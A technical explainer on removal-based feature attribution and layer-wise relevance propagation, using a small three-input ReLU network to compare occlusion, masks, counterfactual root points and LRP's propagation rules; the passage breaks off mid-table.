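# Removal-Based Attribution for Neural Network Predictions and Its Counterfactual Justification

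## Class scores, activations and the relevance assigned to them

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. An attribution method takes the model and a single input and returns a number for each part of that input, such as each pixel of a photograph, word of a sentence or entry in a patient's record. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe these numbers as distributing "credit (or blame)" for the prediction. Researchers use the names attribution, contribution and relevance more or less interchangeably. For images, they usually display the numbers as a heatmap laid over the picture.

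Many of these methods come with a justification based on removal, namely that the relevance of a part shows what somebody would have to take away for the output to disappear. The main example is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the network's units, layer by layer, back to the input. It is not clear whether this justification, though intuitive, supports the particular relevance values, and a network with three inputs is enough to show why.

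### From inputs to a class score

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula built from small, similar pieces. Each piece, a neuron or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, and adds up the products together with one further constant, the bias. The weights set how strongly one unit bears on the next, and the bias shifts the threshold that the sum has to pass. Most units then apply a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the unit's activation. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write the whole step as

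aᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ),

where the aⱼ are the activations of the units that feed unit i, the wᵢⱼ are the weights on those connections and bᵢ is the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, and after training they are the same for every input. Activations change with each input.

In a layered network, the input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the result, and the layers between them are hidden. Without a nonlinear function such as the ReLU between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A ReLU unit is on for some inputs and off for others, so removing parts of the input can switch it off.

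A network that sorts images into classes computes one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Attribution methods usually explain the score rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave a reason for this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they generated images to represent a class. They noted that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. For example, if the score for "cat" is 4 and the only other score, for "dog", is 1, the probability of "cat" is about 0.95. If the dog score falls to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.98, although the cat score has not changed.

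One drawback of working with scores is that a class score of zero has no fixed meaning in a softmax network, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 4 from scores of 4 and 1 gives 0 and −3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. (The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses this property to keep the exponentials from overflowing.) Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, instead assumed a single output with a threshold at zero. A positive value means that the object is present, a negative value that it is absent, and zero that the classifier is maximally uncertain. Later that year, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, used an output that is never negative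 and took zero to mean that the object is absent. Explaining a score by what would bring it to zero requires some interpretation of zero like these.

### A network with three inputs

The network below has three inputs, two hidden units and one class score. All its biases are zero, and the output unit has no ReLU, so the score can be negative.

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

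y = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input x = (1, 2, 1), the hidden activations are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, and the score is y = 6 − 2 = 4.

The most direct way to find out what an input does is to remove it, here by setting it to zero, and run the network again. The input's leave-one-out effect is the score with all inputs present minus the score with that input removed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses this procedure as its benchmark and calls it Occlusion-1. With three inputs, it is also easy to try every combination.

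| Inputs set to zero | h₁ | h₂ | Score y | Effect of the removal | Sum of the single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ | 4 | 1 | 7 | −3 | −3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 7 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The negative effect of x₃ means that this input lowered the score, which rises to 7 without it. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 5 points, more than the entire original score.

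In the row for x₁ and x₂, removing the inputs separately lowers the score by 5 and 2, but removing both lowers it by 5, not 7. With both at zero, the sum inside h₁ is −1, and the ReLU replaces it with 0. If h₁ could be negative, the score would have fallen to 2 × (−1) − 1 = −3, a drop of 7. Once a unit's output is 0, reducing its input further has no effect on the score. The same thing happens in h₂ when x₂ and x₃ are removed together, which leaves the score at 4, as if neither input mattered.

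No set of three numbers, one per input, can therefore reproduce this table. The numbers must be 5, 2 and −3 to match the single removals, but they then give 7 for the pair, which is not the value in the table. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for the five methods they compared, including a version of LRP and Occlusion-1, the attributions add up to the removal effect for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task at hand. Intuitively, three numbers are usually too few to describe the seven different removals that three inputs allow.

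We can also set hidden activations to zero. Setting h₁ to zero and leaving h₂ unchanged lowers the score from 4 to −2, an effect of 6. Setting only h₂ to zero raises the score to 6, an effect of −2. These two effects do add up to the original score, because the last step of the network is linear in h₁ and h₂. An attribution method can assign relevance to hidden activations as well as to inputs, and work on language models mostly concerns hidden activations.

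### Sensitivity, removal and shares

An input's relevance to a score can mean how much the score changes when the input changes slightly, how much it changes when the input is removed, or how much of the score should be attributed to the input. These three values can be quite different.

The gradient measures sensitivity. It lists the slope of the score with respect to each input. If x₁ rises by a tiny amount d, h₁ rises by 2d and h₂ falls by d, so the score rises by 4d + d = 5d. The slope for x₁ is therefore 5. The same calculation gives 1 for x₂ and −3 for x₃. For a large network, backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass, so the gradient takes very little computation. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the size of the slope at each pixel, ignoring its sign, as a saliency map.

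A slope describes how the score would change if the input changed, but it does not explain the score the network produced. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?" The paper also points out that the squared slopes, a common measure of sensitivity, add up to the squared length of the gradient. In the small network this is 25 + 1 + 9 = 35, which has no particular connection to the score of 4. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows a picture of a scooter in which sensitivity is high on the empty street. The empty street is an odd explanation for "scooter", but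 the slopes are correct, because painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the score.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two ideas with an investment example. Suppose that capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and that somebody has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The next dollar should go into the second investment, but the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, because one compares the effect of adding a dollar and the other compares contributions to the total.

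In image classification, removal dates back to the same year as the saliency map. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". Results like these measure how the network responds to a changed input, but they still depend on the experimenter's decisions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 explanation methods by three such decisions: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to watch, and how to condense the results into a number per feature.

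Shares are different because nobody can observe them. Sharing out a score means writing it as a sum with one term for each input. Bach and colleagues read a positive term as evidence for the class and a negative term as evidence against it. The requirement that the terms add up to the score is called conservation, or completeness. One simple way to meet it in the small network is to multiply each input by its slope, which gives 5, 2 and −3, for a total of 4. Samek and colleagues propose the same division for a linear classifier, because they hold that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier is sensitive to it.

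These are again the leave-one-out effects, so removal and sharing seem to agree in this example. This is partly luck, because the network has no biases and no single removal pushes a hidden unit past the point where it switches off, so the score changes linearly during each removal. This linearity is not guaranteed in deep networks.

Conservation is a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues mention two rules that satisfy it for any image with a positive score but explain nothing. One gives every pixel an equal share of the score, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues construct a less obvious example for a linear classifier, a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute value of each term. The small network computes 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ near x = (1, 2, 1), where the terms are 5, 2 and −3, so the rule applies to it directly.

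| Input | Value | Slope | Slope times input | Equal shares | Shares by size of term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| x₃ | 1 | −3 | −3 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last column, x₃ receives positive relevance, and more of it than x₂, although removing x₃ raises the score from 4 to 7. Bach and colleagues reject the rule as unrealistic for many classification problems. They also concede that conservation alone neither determines a unique division of relevance nor guarantees a meaningful one.

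### What a removal would have to justify

The removal argument might justify a particular division of the score. Setting all three inputs to zero eliminates the score of 4, which explains in a sense why there are 4 points to share out. But this is equally true whether one prefers to assign 5, 2 and −3, to assign equal shares, or to give all 4 points to x₁, so it is unclear whether it justifies any one of these divisions.

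The question grew out of the image heatmaps of 2013 to 2017. Earlier methods used gradients or covered parts of the image with grey squares, and later ones divided the class score among the pixels. Montavon and colleagues defended this division by comparing the image with a root point, a similar image in which the object and the score are both gone. The question matters now because researchers apply the same techniques to the internal components of language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) assign relevance to individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, hoping to find reasoning steps that the model does not put into words. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), testing components by changing their activations one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. A relevance method scores them all in a single backward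 pass, so researchers have a strong incentive to rely on relevance without carrying out the interventions.

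## Removing features, and the smallest removal that eliminates a score

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and cannot run with one missing, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. The measured effect depends on the replacement. In the network with three inputs, x₁ is 1 and the score is 4. Replacing x₁ with r while keeping x₂ and x₃ fixed changes the score to 5r − 1, provided r lies between −0.5 and 3, where both hidden units stay on. The effect is then 5(1 − r). Replacing x₁ with zero gives the leave-one-out effect of 5. If x₁ averaged 1 over the data, replacing it with its average would have no effect. If it averaged 2, the effect would be −5, and x₁ would look like evidence against the class.

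### Ways to replace a feature

The simplest replacements are constants, namely zero and the average. Images also allow blurring and inpainting. Blurring replaces each pixel in a region with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which erases detail. Covert and colleagues do not count this as full removal, because the blurred region still depends on the original pixels, and a large smooth object such as a mountain stays visible. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the region with content that fits the rest of the picture. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) does this by sampling what the missing region might have contained.

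For tabular data, a common way to remove features is to replace their values with those from other, randomly chosen inputs and average the resulting scores. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a six-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Conditional averaging avoids them by using only values that occur together with those of the remaining features.

These operations can give very different results. Suppose x₁ is 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half, but is 1 in 90% of the inputs with x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 1.

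| Replacement for x₁ | Score after removal | Effect of removing x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | 5 |
| The average, 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Values from any other input, scores averaged | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Values from inputs with the same x₂ and x₃, scores averaged | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The two middle rows agree only because the score is linear in x₁ between 0 and 1. All four rows describe the same network and input, yet the largest effect is ten times the smallest.

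Another way to avoid artificial inputs is to train a second model without the feature and compare the two predictions. But the second model may rely on other features to make up for the missing one. In that case, the comparison measures how much the feature adds to what the data can predict, rather than how the original network arrived at its score. This method also takes a lot of computation, since every combination of features needs its own model.

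### Replacements that carry information

Zero is often an informative input to a network. Suppose a unit detects darkness by computing max(0, 1 − b), where b is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A black pixel has b = 0 and gives an activation of 1. Setting it to zero changes nothing, so its measured effect is 0, although the activation depends on this pixel alone. Setting a white pixel to zero raises the activation from 0 to 1, so the "removal" adds evidence. Sarpong and Commey note that black pixels are themselves features in image models, and that an average input can be highly atypical too. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a green patch, which may indicate grass and so raise the probability of animals often seen with grass, such as giraffes.

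In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested a range of replacements on image classifiers, including noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and local averages. They wanted a replacement that removes information, measured by the fall in the class scores, without producing images very unlike the ones the network normally receives. None of the existing replacements did both. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images, and inpainting did not solve the problem. Most replacements were also not neutral, since the classifiers still confidently predicted some class when the whole image consisted of the replacement.

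It is also not obvious that replacements should be realistic. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared attributions that use a generative model to construct the baseline with attributions that use random noise. Across three datasets and two types of classifier, noise did better on standard tests that delete or insert pixels. I would not read too much into the ranking, because these tests also replace pixels with something, but it does count against assuming that a more realistic replacement gives a better attribution.

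### The argument for conditional averaging

Covert and colleagues do think that one operation has a principled claim. A classifier that outputs probabilities estimates how likely each class is, given the full input. They propose to read the classifier with some features removed in the same way, as an estimate of how likely each class is given only the features that remain. The rules of probability then leave a single option:

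F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here S is the set of features that remain, x_S their values, f the original model and F the model after the removal. The right-hand side uses conditional averaging, which averages f over all full inputs that share the values x_S and weights each input by how often it occurs.

Several operations approximate it with less computation, under extra assumptions. Replacing the removed features with values from randomly chosen inputs gives the same result if the features are independent, and replacing them with their average values does so if the model is also linear. Separately trained models give the same result if each is optimal. Replacing a feature with a constant such as zero is exactly right only for an imaginary world where the feature always has that value.

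The proof applies only if the output can be read as a probability or, in a version for regression, as an expected value. It therefore does not cover class scores before the softmax, which most relevance methods explain. A bigger problem, which Covert and colleagues acknowledge, is that conditional averaging can make a feature look important even if the model does not use it. Suppose the small network has a fourth input x₄ whose weights are all zero, and that x₄ always equals x₁ in the data. If we remove x₁ but keep x₄, conditional averaging fills x₁ back in as 1, and the score stays at 4. If we then remove x₄ as well, the score falls to 3.5, even though the network does not use x₄.

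*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and says the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. That seems right. Relevance is supposed to describe how a particular network computed a particular score, so I don't think conditional averaging can be the standard for it, even if it is useful for learning about the data.

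### The least harmful constant

Removing a hidden activation raises the same difficulty, and it is even less clear what a neutral value would be. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways replacing an activation can damage a model. Deletion removes information that the activation carried about the input. Spoofing introduces false information, which may make the model treat the input like a different one or conflict with the remaining activations in ways that never occurred in training. A measure of importance should capture only deletion.

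Their proposal, optimal ablation, is to replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = argminₐ E[L(Mₐ(X), M(X))],

where M is the original model, Mₐ is the model with the activation fixed at a, and L is the loss, a measure of how far the two outputs differ. The average runs over inputs X from a chosen task. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several constants, and the average damage of several constants is at least as large as the damage of the best one.

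The best constant, a*, can differ from the average activation. Suppose an activation is 0 on three-quarters of inputs and 4 on the rest, and the next unit computes max(0, a − 1), so its output is usually 0 and sometimes 3. Replacing the activation with its average, 1, gives an output of 0 and a mean squared error of 2.25. Setting it to zero gives the same error, and using a value drawn from another input gives an error of 3.375. The best constant is a* = 1.75, which gives an output of 0.75 and an error of about 1.69.

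Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss when values from other inputs were used. The optimal constant carries no information about the input, so the extra loss under the other methods, including almost nine-tenths of the loss under zero ablation, must come from spoofing.

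This is strong evidence that zero ablation measures more than lost information, but optimal ablation also has limits. It requires a small optimisation for every component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, starts each constant at the average activation and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps. The constant is also optimised for a whole task rather than for one prediction. For a single input, it may be close to the activation's actual value, so the removal has almost no effect.

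### From many removals to one number per feature

The replacement for removed features is one of Covert and colleagues' three choices. The other two are which model behaviour to measure and how to summarize the results. The behaviour might be the output for one class, the error relative to the correct label, or the average error over a dataset, and this choice can change which feature seems to matter. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus moved their grey square across a picture of a car and recorded both the probability of the correct class and the activity of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer. A feature map is a grid of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. This one responded most to the text on the car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel.

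In this scheme, Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion method replaces features with zeros, measures the prediction, and scores each feature (or patch) by its leave-one-out effect. The grey square they used is not exactly zero, but a typical grey ends up close to zero because they subtracted the average image from every picture before passing it to the network.

Other summaries use other parts of the same data. One is the score with only one feature present. Another method, RISE, covers random parts of the image and averages the score over the cases where a given pixel stays visible. The table applies these summaries to the small network, replacing removed features with zero and using the class score as the behaviour.

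| Summary | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score lost when only this input is removed (occlusion) | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Score gained when only this input is present | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Average score over all combinations with this input (RISE) | 4.25 | 3 | 1 |

RISE gives x₃ a positive number, although removing x₃ from the full input raises the score. This happens because RISE does not compare its average with the average score of the combinations that lack x₃, which is 3.25. The most popular summary is the Shapley value, a weighted average of a feature's effects over all combinations of the other features. Every summary uses the results of the same removals, but one still has to choose how to summarize them.

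### The smallest region that has to go

So far, the experimenter chooses a removal and measures its effect. The experimenter can instead look for the smallest part of the input whose removal eliminates the score. This is closer to the usual justification of relevance, which appeals to what someone would have to remove.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned this into an optimisation problem. A mask m assigns each pixel a number between 0, for complete replacement, and 1, for no change. The best mask is

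m* = argminₘ λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)),

where Φ(x; m) is the picture after the replacement and f_c is the model's output for class c, in their experiments a softmax probability. The term ‖1 − m‖₁ adds up how much of the picture the mask removes, and λ sets the price of removing more. Fong and Vedaldi also define the opposite problem, in which the mask keeps as little of the picture as possible while preserving the output.

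Because a mask is a direct edit to the picture, anyone can check it by running the model again. In one test, a heatmap method that passes values backwards through the network, as LRP does, highlighted the rear bumper of a truck. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen with the help of the learned mask lowered it substantially. This shows that removing a highlighted region does not always lower the output, though one picture is not enough to discredit the method.

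Dabkowski and Gal give names to the two kinds of region. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part of an image whose removal prevents a confident classification. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part that allows a confident classification on its own. These can look very different. In a photograph of several seals, part of one seal's face was enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident, but to destroy the prediction the mask had to cover a much larger area with all the evidence for seals. Dabkowski and Gal look for a region that does well on both counts. They minimise

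λ₁TV(M) + λ₂AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄.

TV(M) penalises ragged masks and AV(M) penalises large ones. The third term rewards masks that preserve the class in the region they keep, and the last penalises any sign of the class in the rest of the image. A second network is trained to produce the mask in one pass, which avoids solving the optimisation separately for each image.

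All of these objectives add up quantities with no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the 2017 version for this: a different λ gives a different mask, and nothing says which λ is right. They fix the area instead. For each area a, they look for the smooth mask that keeps a fraction a of the image and makes the class score as high as possible. They then take the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen threshold Φ₀:

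a* = min{a : Φ(mₐ ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀},

where mₐ ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. The result has a clear meaning, at least if the optimiser has found the best mask: no smaller region would have been enough. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the entire image did. Some of the remaining 85% must have counted against the class.

The small network behaves similarly. Setting only x₃ to zero raises the score from 4 to 7. The smallest destroying set is x₁ alone, because setting it to zero lowers the score to −1, while removing either of the other inputs alone leaves it above zero. The smallest set that preserves a score of 4 is also x₁ alone. But the smallest destroying set depends on the threshold. If a fall to 2 were enough, removing x₂ alone would also suffice, and there would be two smallest sets.

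### Counterfactual explanations and the nearest root

Removing x₁ completely takes the score below zero, which is more than the question requires. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.2 is enough, since it gives h₁ = 1.4 and h₂ = 2.8, and so y = 2.8 − 2.8 = 0. Once partial changes are allowed, it is not clear why they should all be reductions.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, drop that restriction. In their example, a bank refuses somebody a loan because of an income of £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states which values led to the result and which other values, with everything else constant, would have led to a different one. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. To find the changed input x′, Wachter and colleagues solve

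min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. In practice they keep raising λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. With y′ = 0, the solution is the root point nearest to the actual input.

"Nearest" depends on the distance, however. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, each scaled by how much the feature varies in the data, because this tends to change only a few features. Squared Euclidean distance tends to spread small changes over all of them. The small network has many roots, and these are four of them:

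| Root point (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 2, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.43, 1.89, 1.34) | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| (1, 2, 2.33) | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 4.00 | 2.45 |

The nearest root by the sum of absolute changes is the one that only lowers x₁. The nearest root by Euclidean distance is (0.43, 1.89, 1.34), which lowers x₁ and x₂ but raises x₃ from 1 to 1.34. This root makes sense as a counterfactual because x₃ counts against the class, but it doesn't show what has to be removed, since it eliminates the score partly by adding to x₃.

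A nearby root can also be an impossible input. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for nearby inputs that would bring the prediction to the average. With unscaled squared distance, the search returned fractions and negative numbers for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, one student's grade average had to fall from 3.7 to −1.6.

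### Why the nearest root of an image can be invisible

For images, the trouble is worse, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the score is linear near the input, f(x) = w·x + b. As *DeepFool* (2015) explains, the shortest way to a root is the perpendicular one. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the required change as

η* = −f(x)w / ‖w‖².

Each input moves in proportion to its own slope. In the small network, w = (5, 1, −3), ‖w‖² = 35 and f(x) = 4, so the change is (−0.57, −0.11, +0.34), which leads to the root above. (Both hidden units stay on within this distance in every direction, so no closer root exists.)

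A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the class score is 10 and every slope has a size of 0.01, with either sign. Then ‖w‖² is about 15, and each value has to change by 10 × 0.01 / 15, or about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each change has little effect alone, but together they lower the score to zero because each is in the direction that reduces it. Lowering the score to zero by blacking out pixels would require changing at least 1,000 values, even if each started at full brightness and had a positive slope.

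Real networks are not linear, so *DeepFool* takes a step, recalculates the slopes and repeats until the class changes. The point it reaches may not be the nearest one. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) notes that the smallest change must meet the boundary between the classes at a right angle, and found that *DeepFool*'s changes did not, although they were still small. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports an experiment with LeNet, an early network for handwritten digits, in which an attacker could change the class of over 90% of test images without altering any pixel by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These attacks look for the point where two class scores are equal rather than where one score is zero, but the geometry is the same if f is replaced by the difference between the scores.

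Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name". The counterfactual is true of the network, since changing the pixels slightly in this way would have changed the classification, but the object is still plainly visible. Montavon and colleagues intend a root point to be an image in which the object is absent and the score is zero, but searching for the nearest root does not ensure that the object is absent. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it is at least as important for the changed input to be possible as for it to be close, and that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for images.

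Deletion masks have the same problem, even though they can only replace pixels. Fong and Vedaldi's basic objective produced masks with fine swirls along the rim of a cup and, in another picture, sharp patterns in the sky instead of a mask over the pole that the model had recognised. Dabkowski and Gal show a nearly invisible mask after which the classifier no longer recognises a tabby cat. Both papers restricted the search to prevent this. Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask by small random amounts, computed it at low resolution and penalised abrupt changes in it. Dabkowski and Gal also varied the replacement at random, so that no mask would work only with a particular one. These measures produce masks that cover recognisable objects, but the answer then reflects both the network and the researchers' view of what a reasonable removal looks like.

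### From a smallest removal to shares

Even if we accept some set of restrictions and find the smallest removal, we still do not have a relevance value for each input, because a pixel is either in the destroying region or not. Several removals may also tie for smallest. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) handles such ties by joining all the closest changes with "or" in one statement. In one of its examples, the explanation is that changing x₂ or x₃ would change the prediction. This is a reasonable account of what would have to be different, but it does not measure how much of the score belongs to x₂.

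In a mask with values between 0 and 1, each value is the degree to which the optimiser replaced a pixel. These values look more like relevance, but they need not add up to the score. A root point is a list of changed inputs, in units such as brightness or pounds of income. Turning it into shares of the score requires a rule for converting input changes into amounts of score. Taylor decomposition, for instance, multiplies each change by a slope. The result depends on both the root and the rule, and the fact that the score is zero at the root does not determine either choice.

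## How layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a class score into shares without searching for a root point. Bach and colleagues designed it to use only the network's weights and the activations from one run on the actual input.

### The algorithm

During the ordinary forward run, each unit i computes the sum

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ,

where the product wᵢⱼaⱼ is the contribution of unit j to unit i. The backward pass reuses these numbers:

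1. Set the relevance of the output unit for the chosen class to its score, and the relevance of all other outputs to zero.
2. Divide the relevance Rᵢ of each unit i among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Unit j gets the message (wᵢⱼaⱼ / zᵢ)Rᵢ.
3. Add up the messages that arrive at each unit j, which gives Rⱼ = Σᵢ (wᵢⱼaⱼ / zᵢ)Rᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one layer further down until the relevance reaches the input.

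This is the basic propagation rule, the 0-rule. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. A unit that is off has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and gets no relevance back.

In the network with three inputs, the score of 4 is the sum of 2h₁ = 6 and −h₂ = −2. Hidden unit h₁ therefore receives 6/4 × 4 = 6, and h₂ receives −2/4 × 4 = −2. The next step divides these two amounts among the inputs.

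| Input | Contribution to h₁ | Message from h₁ | Contribution to h₂ | Message from h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| x₂ | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| x₃ | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The message of +1 from h₂ to x₁ is positive because x₁ lowers h₂, and h₂ lowers the score. Without biases, the fractions at each unit add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, which is 4 here.

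Bach and colleagues define LRP by two conditions, not by this formula. A unit's relevance must equal both the sum of the messages it receives from above and the sum of the messages it passes on below. Any procedure that meets both conditions counts as LRP. They chose proportional messages because these reflect what each unit contributed in the forward run.

### When the 0-rule equals gradient times input

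The relevances 5, 2 and −3 are the same as slope times input, and the same as the leave-one-out effects. The match with slope times input is not a coincidence. Consider the path from x₁ through h₁ to the output. The 0-rule multiplies the score by one fraction per step:

(2x₁ / z₁) × (2h₁ / y) × y.

The two y's cancel, and so do h₁ and z₁, which are equal because h₁ is on. This leaves 2 × 2 × x₁, the product of the weights along the path times the input. Adding these products over all paths through active units gives the slope times the input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Not Just a Black Box* for ReLU networks of any depth, provided that every layer uses the 0-rule and the denominator includes the bias.

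Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) stressed in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* that LRP "does not use gradients". This is true of the procedure, but in a ReLU network the 0-rule gives the same scores as a method that uses gradients.

For other activation functions, the two give different results. Ancona and colleagues showed that the rule replaces the slope of each activation function f with the ratio f(z)/z. For tanh, an S-shaped function through the origin, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01 and grows without limit as z approaches zero. In their tests on handwritten digits, relevance in sigmoid networks was concentrated on a few pixels and the heatmaps were not meaningful.

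### When it equals a removal

Whether the 0-rule matches the leave-one-out effects depends on the input. Ancona and colleagues express the leave-one-out effect as the input times the average slope of the score as the input falls from its actual value to zero. In a ReLU network, the 0-rule uses only the slope at the actual value. The two are certain to agree if the score changes linearly throughout the removal.

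With the input (3, 2, 0), the same network has h₁ = 8 and a score of 16. The sum inside h₂ is −1, so h₂ is off. The 0-rule gives x₁ a relevance of 12 and x₂ a relevance of 4, but removing x₁ lowers the score by 14, to 2. The score falls by 4 as x₁ drops from 3 to 2, then by 5 per unit below 2 because h₂ switches on. The 0-rule leaves out the 2 points that come from x₁ keeping h₂ off, because an inactive unit has no relevance to pass on.

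For the last hidden layer, where the remaining step is linear, relevance always equals the effect of setting an activation to zero, as with the 6 and −2 above. In earlier layers, agreement depends on whether the removal switches any later unit on or off. Ancona and colleagues found that a very shallow network for classifying film reviews behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing more or less independently of the others. All the methods they compared gave nearly the same results on that network.

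### What a bias absorbs

A bias is part of zᵢ but does not belong to any unit in the layer below. If it stays in the denominator, it takes a share of the relevance that no input receives. Bach and colleagues give the sum of the messages that unit i sends as

Rᵢ(1 − bᵢ/zᵢ).

Suppose h₁ has a bias of −1.5 and the input is again (1, 2, 1). Then h₁ falls from 3 to 1.5, and the score is 3 − 2 = 1. The relevance of h₁ is 3, but its messages to the inputs are 4, 4 and −2, which add up to 6. The bias receives the remaining −3. The total relevance of the three inputs is 4, although the score is only 1. The score at an all-zero input is 0, so the total also doesn't match the difference between the two scores, which is 1.

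Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation but also changes the result. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write the basic rule this way in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*.

| Calculation, with a bias of −1.5 in h₁ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
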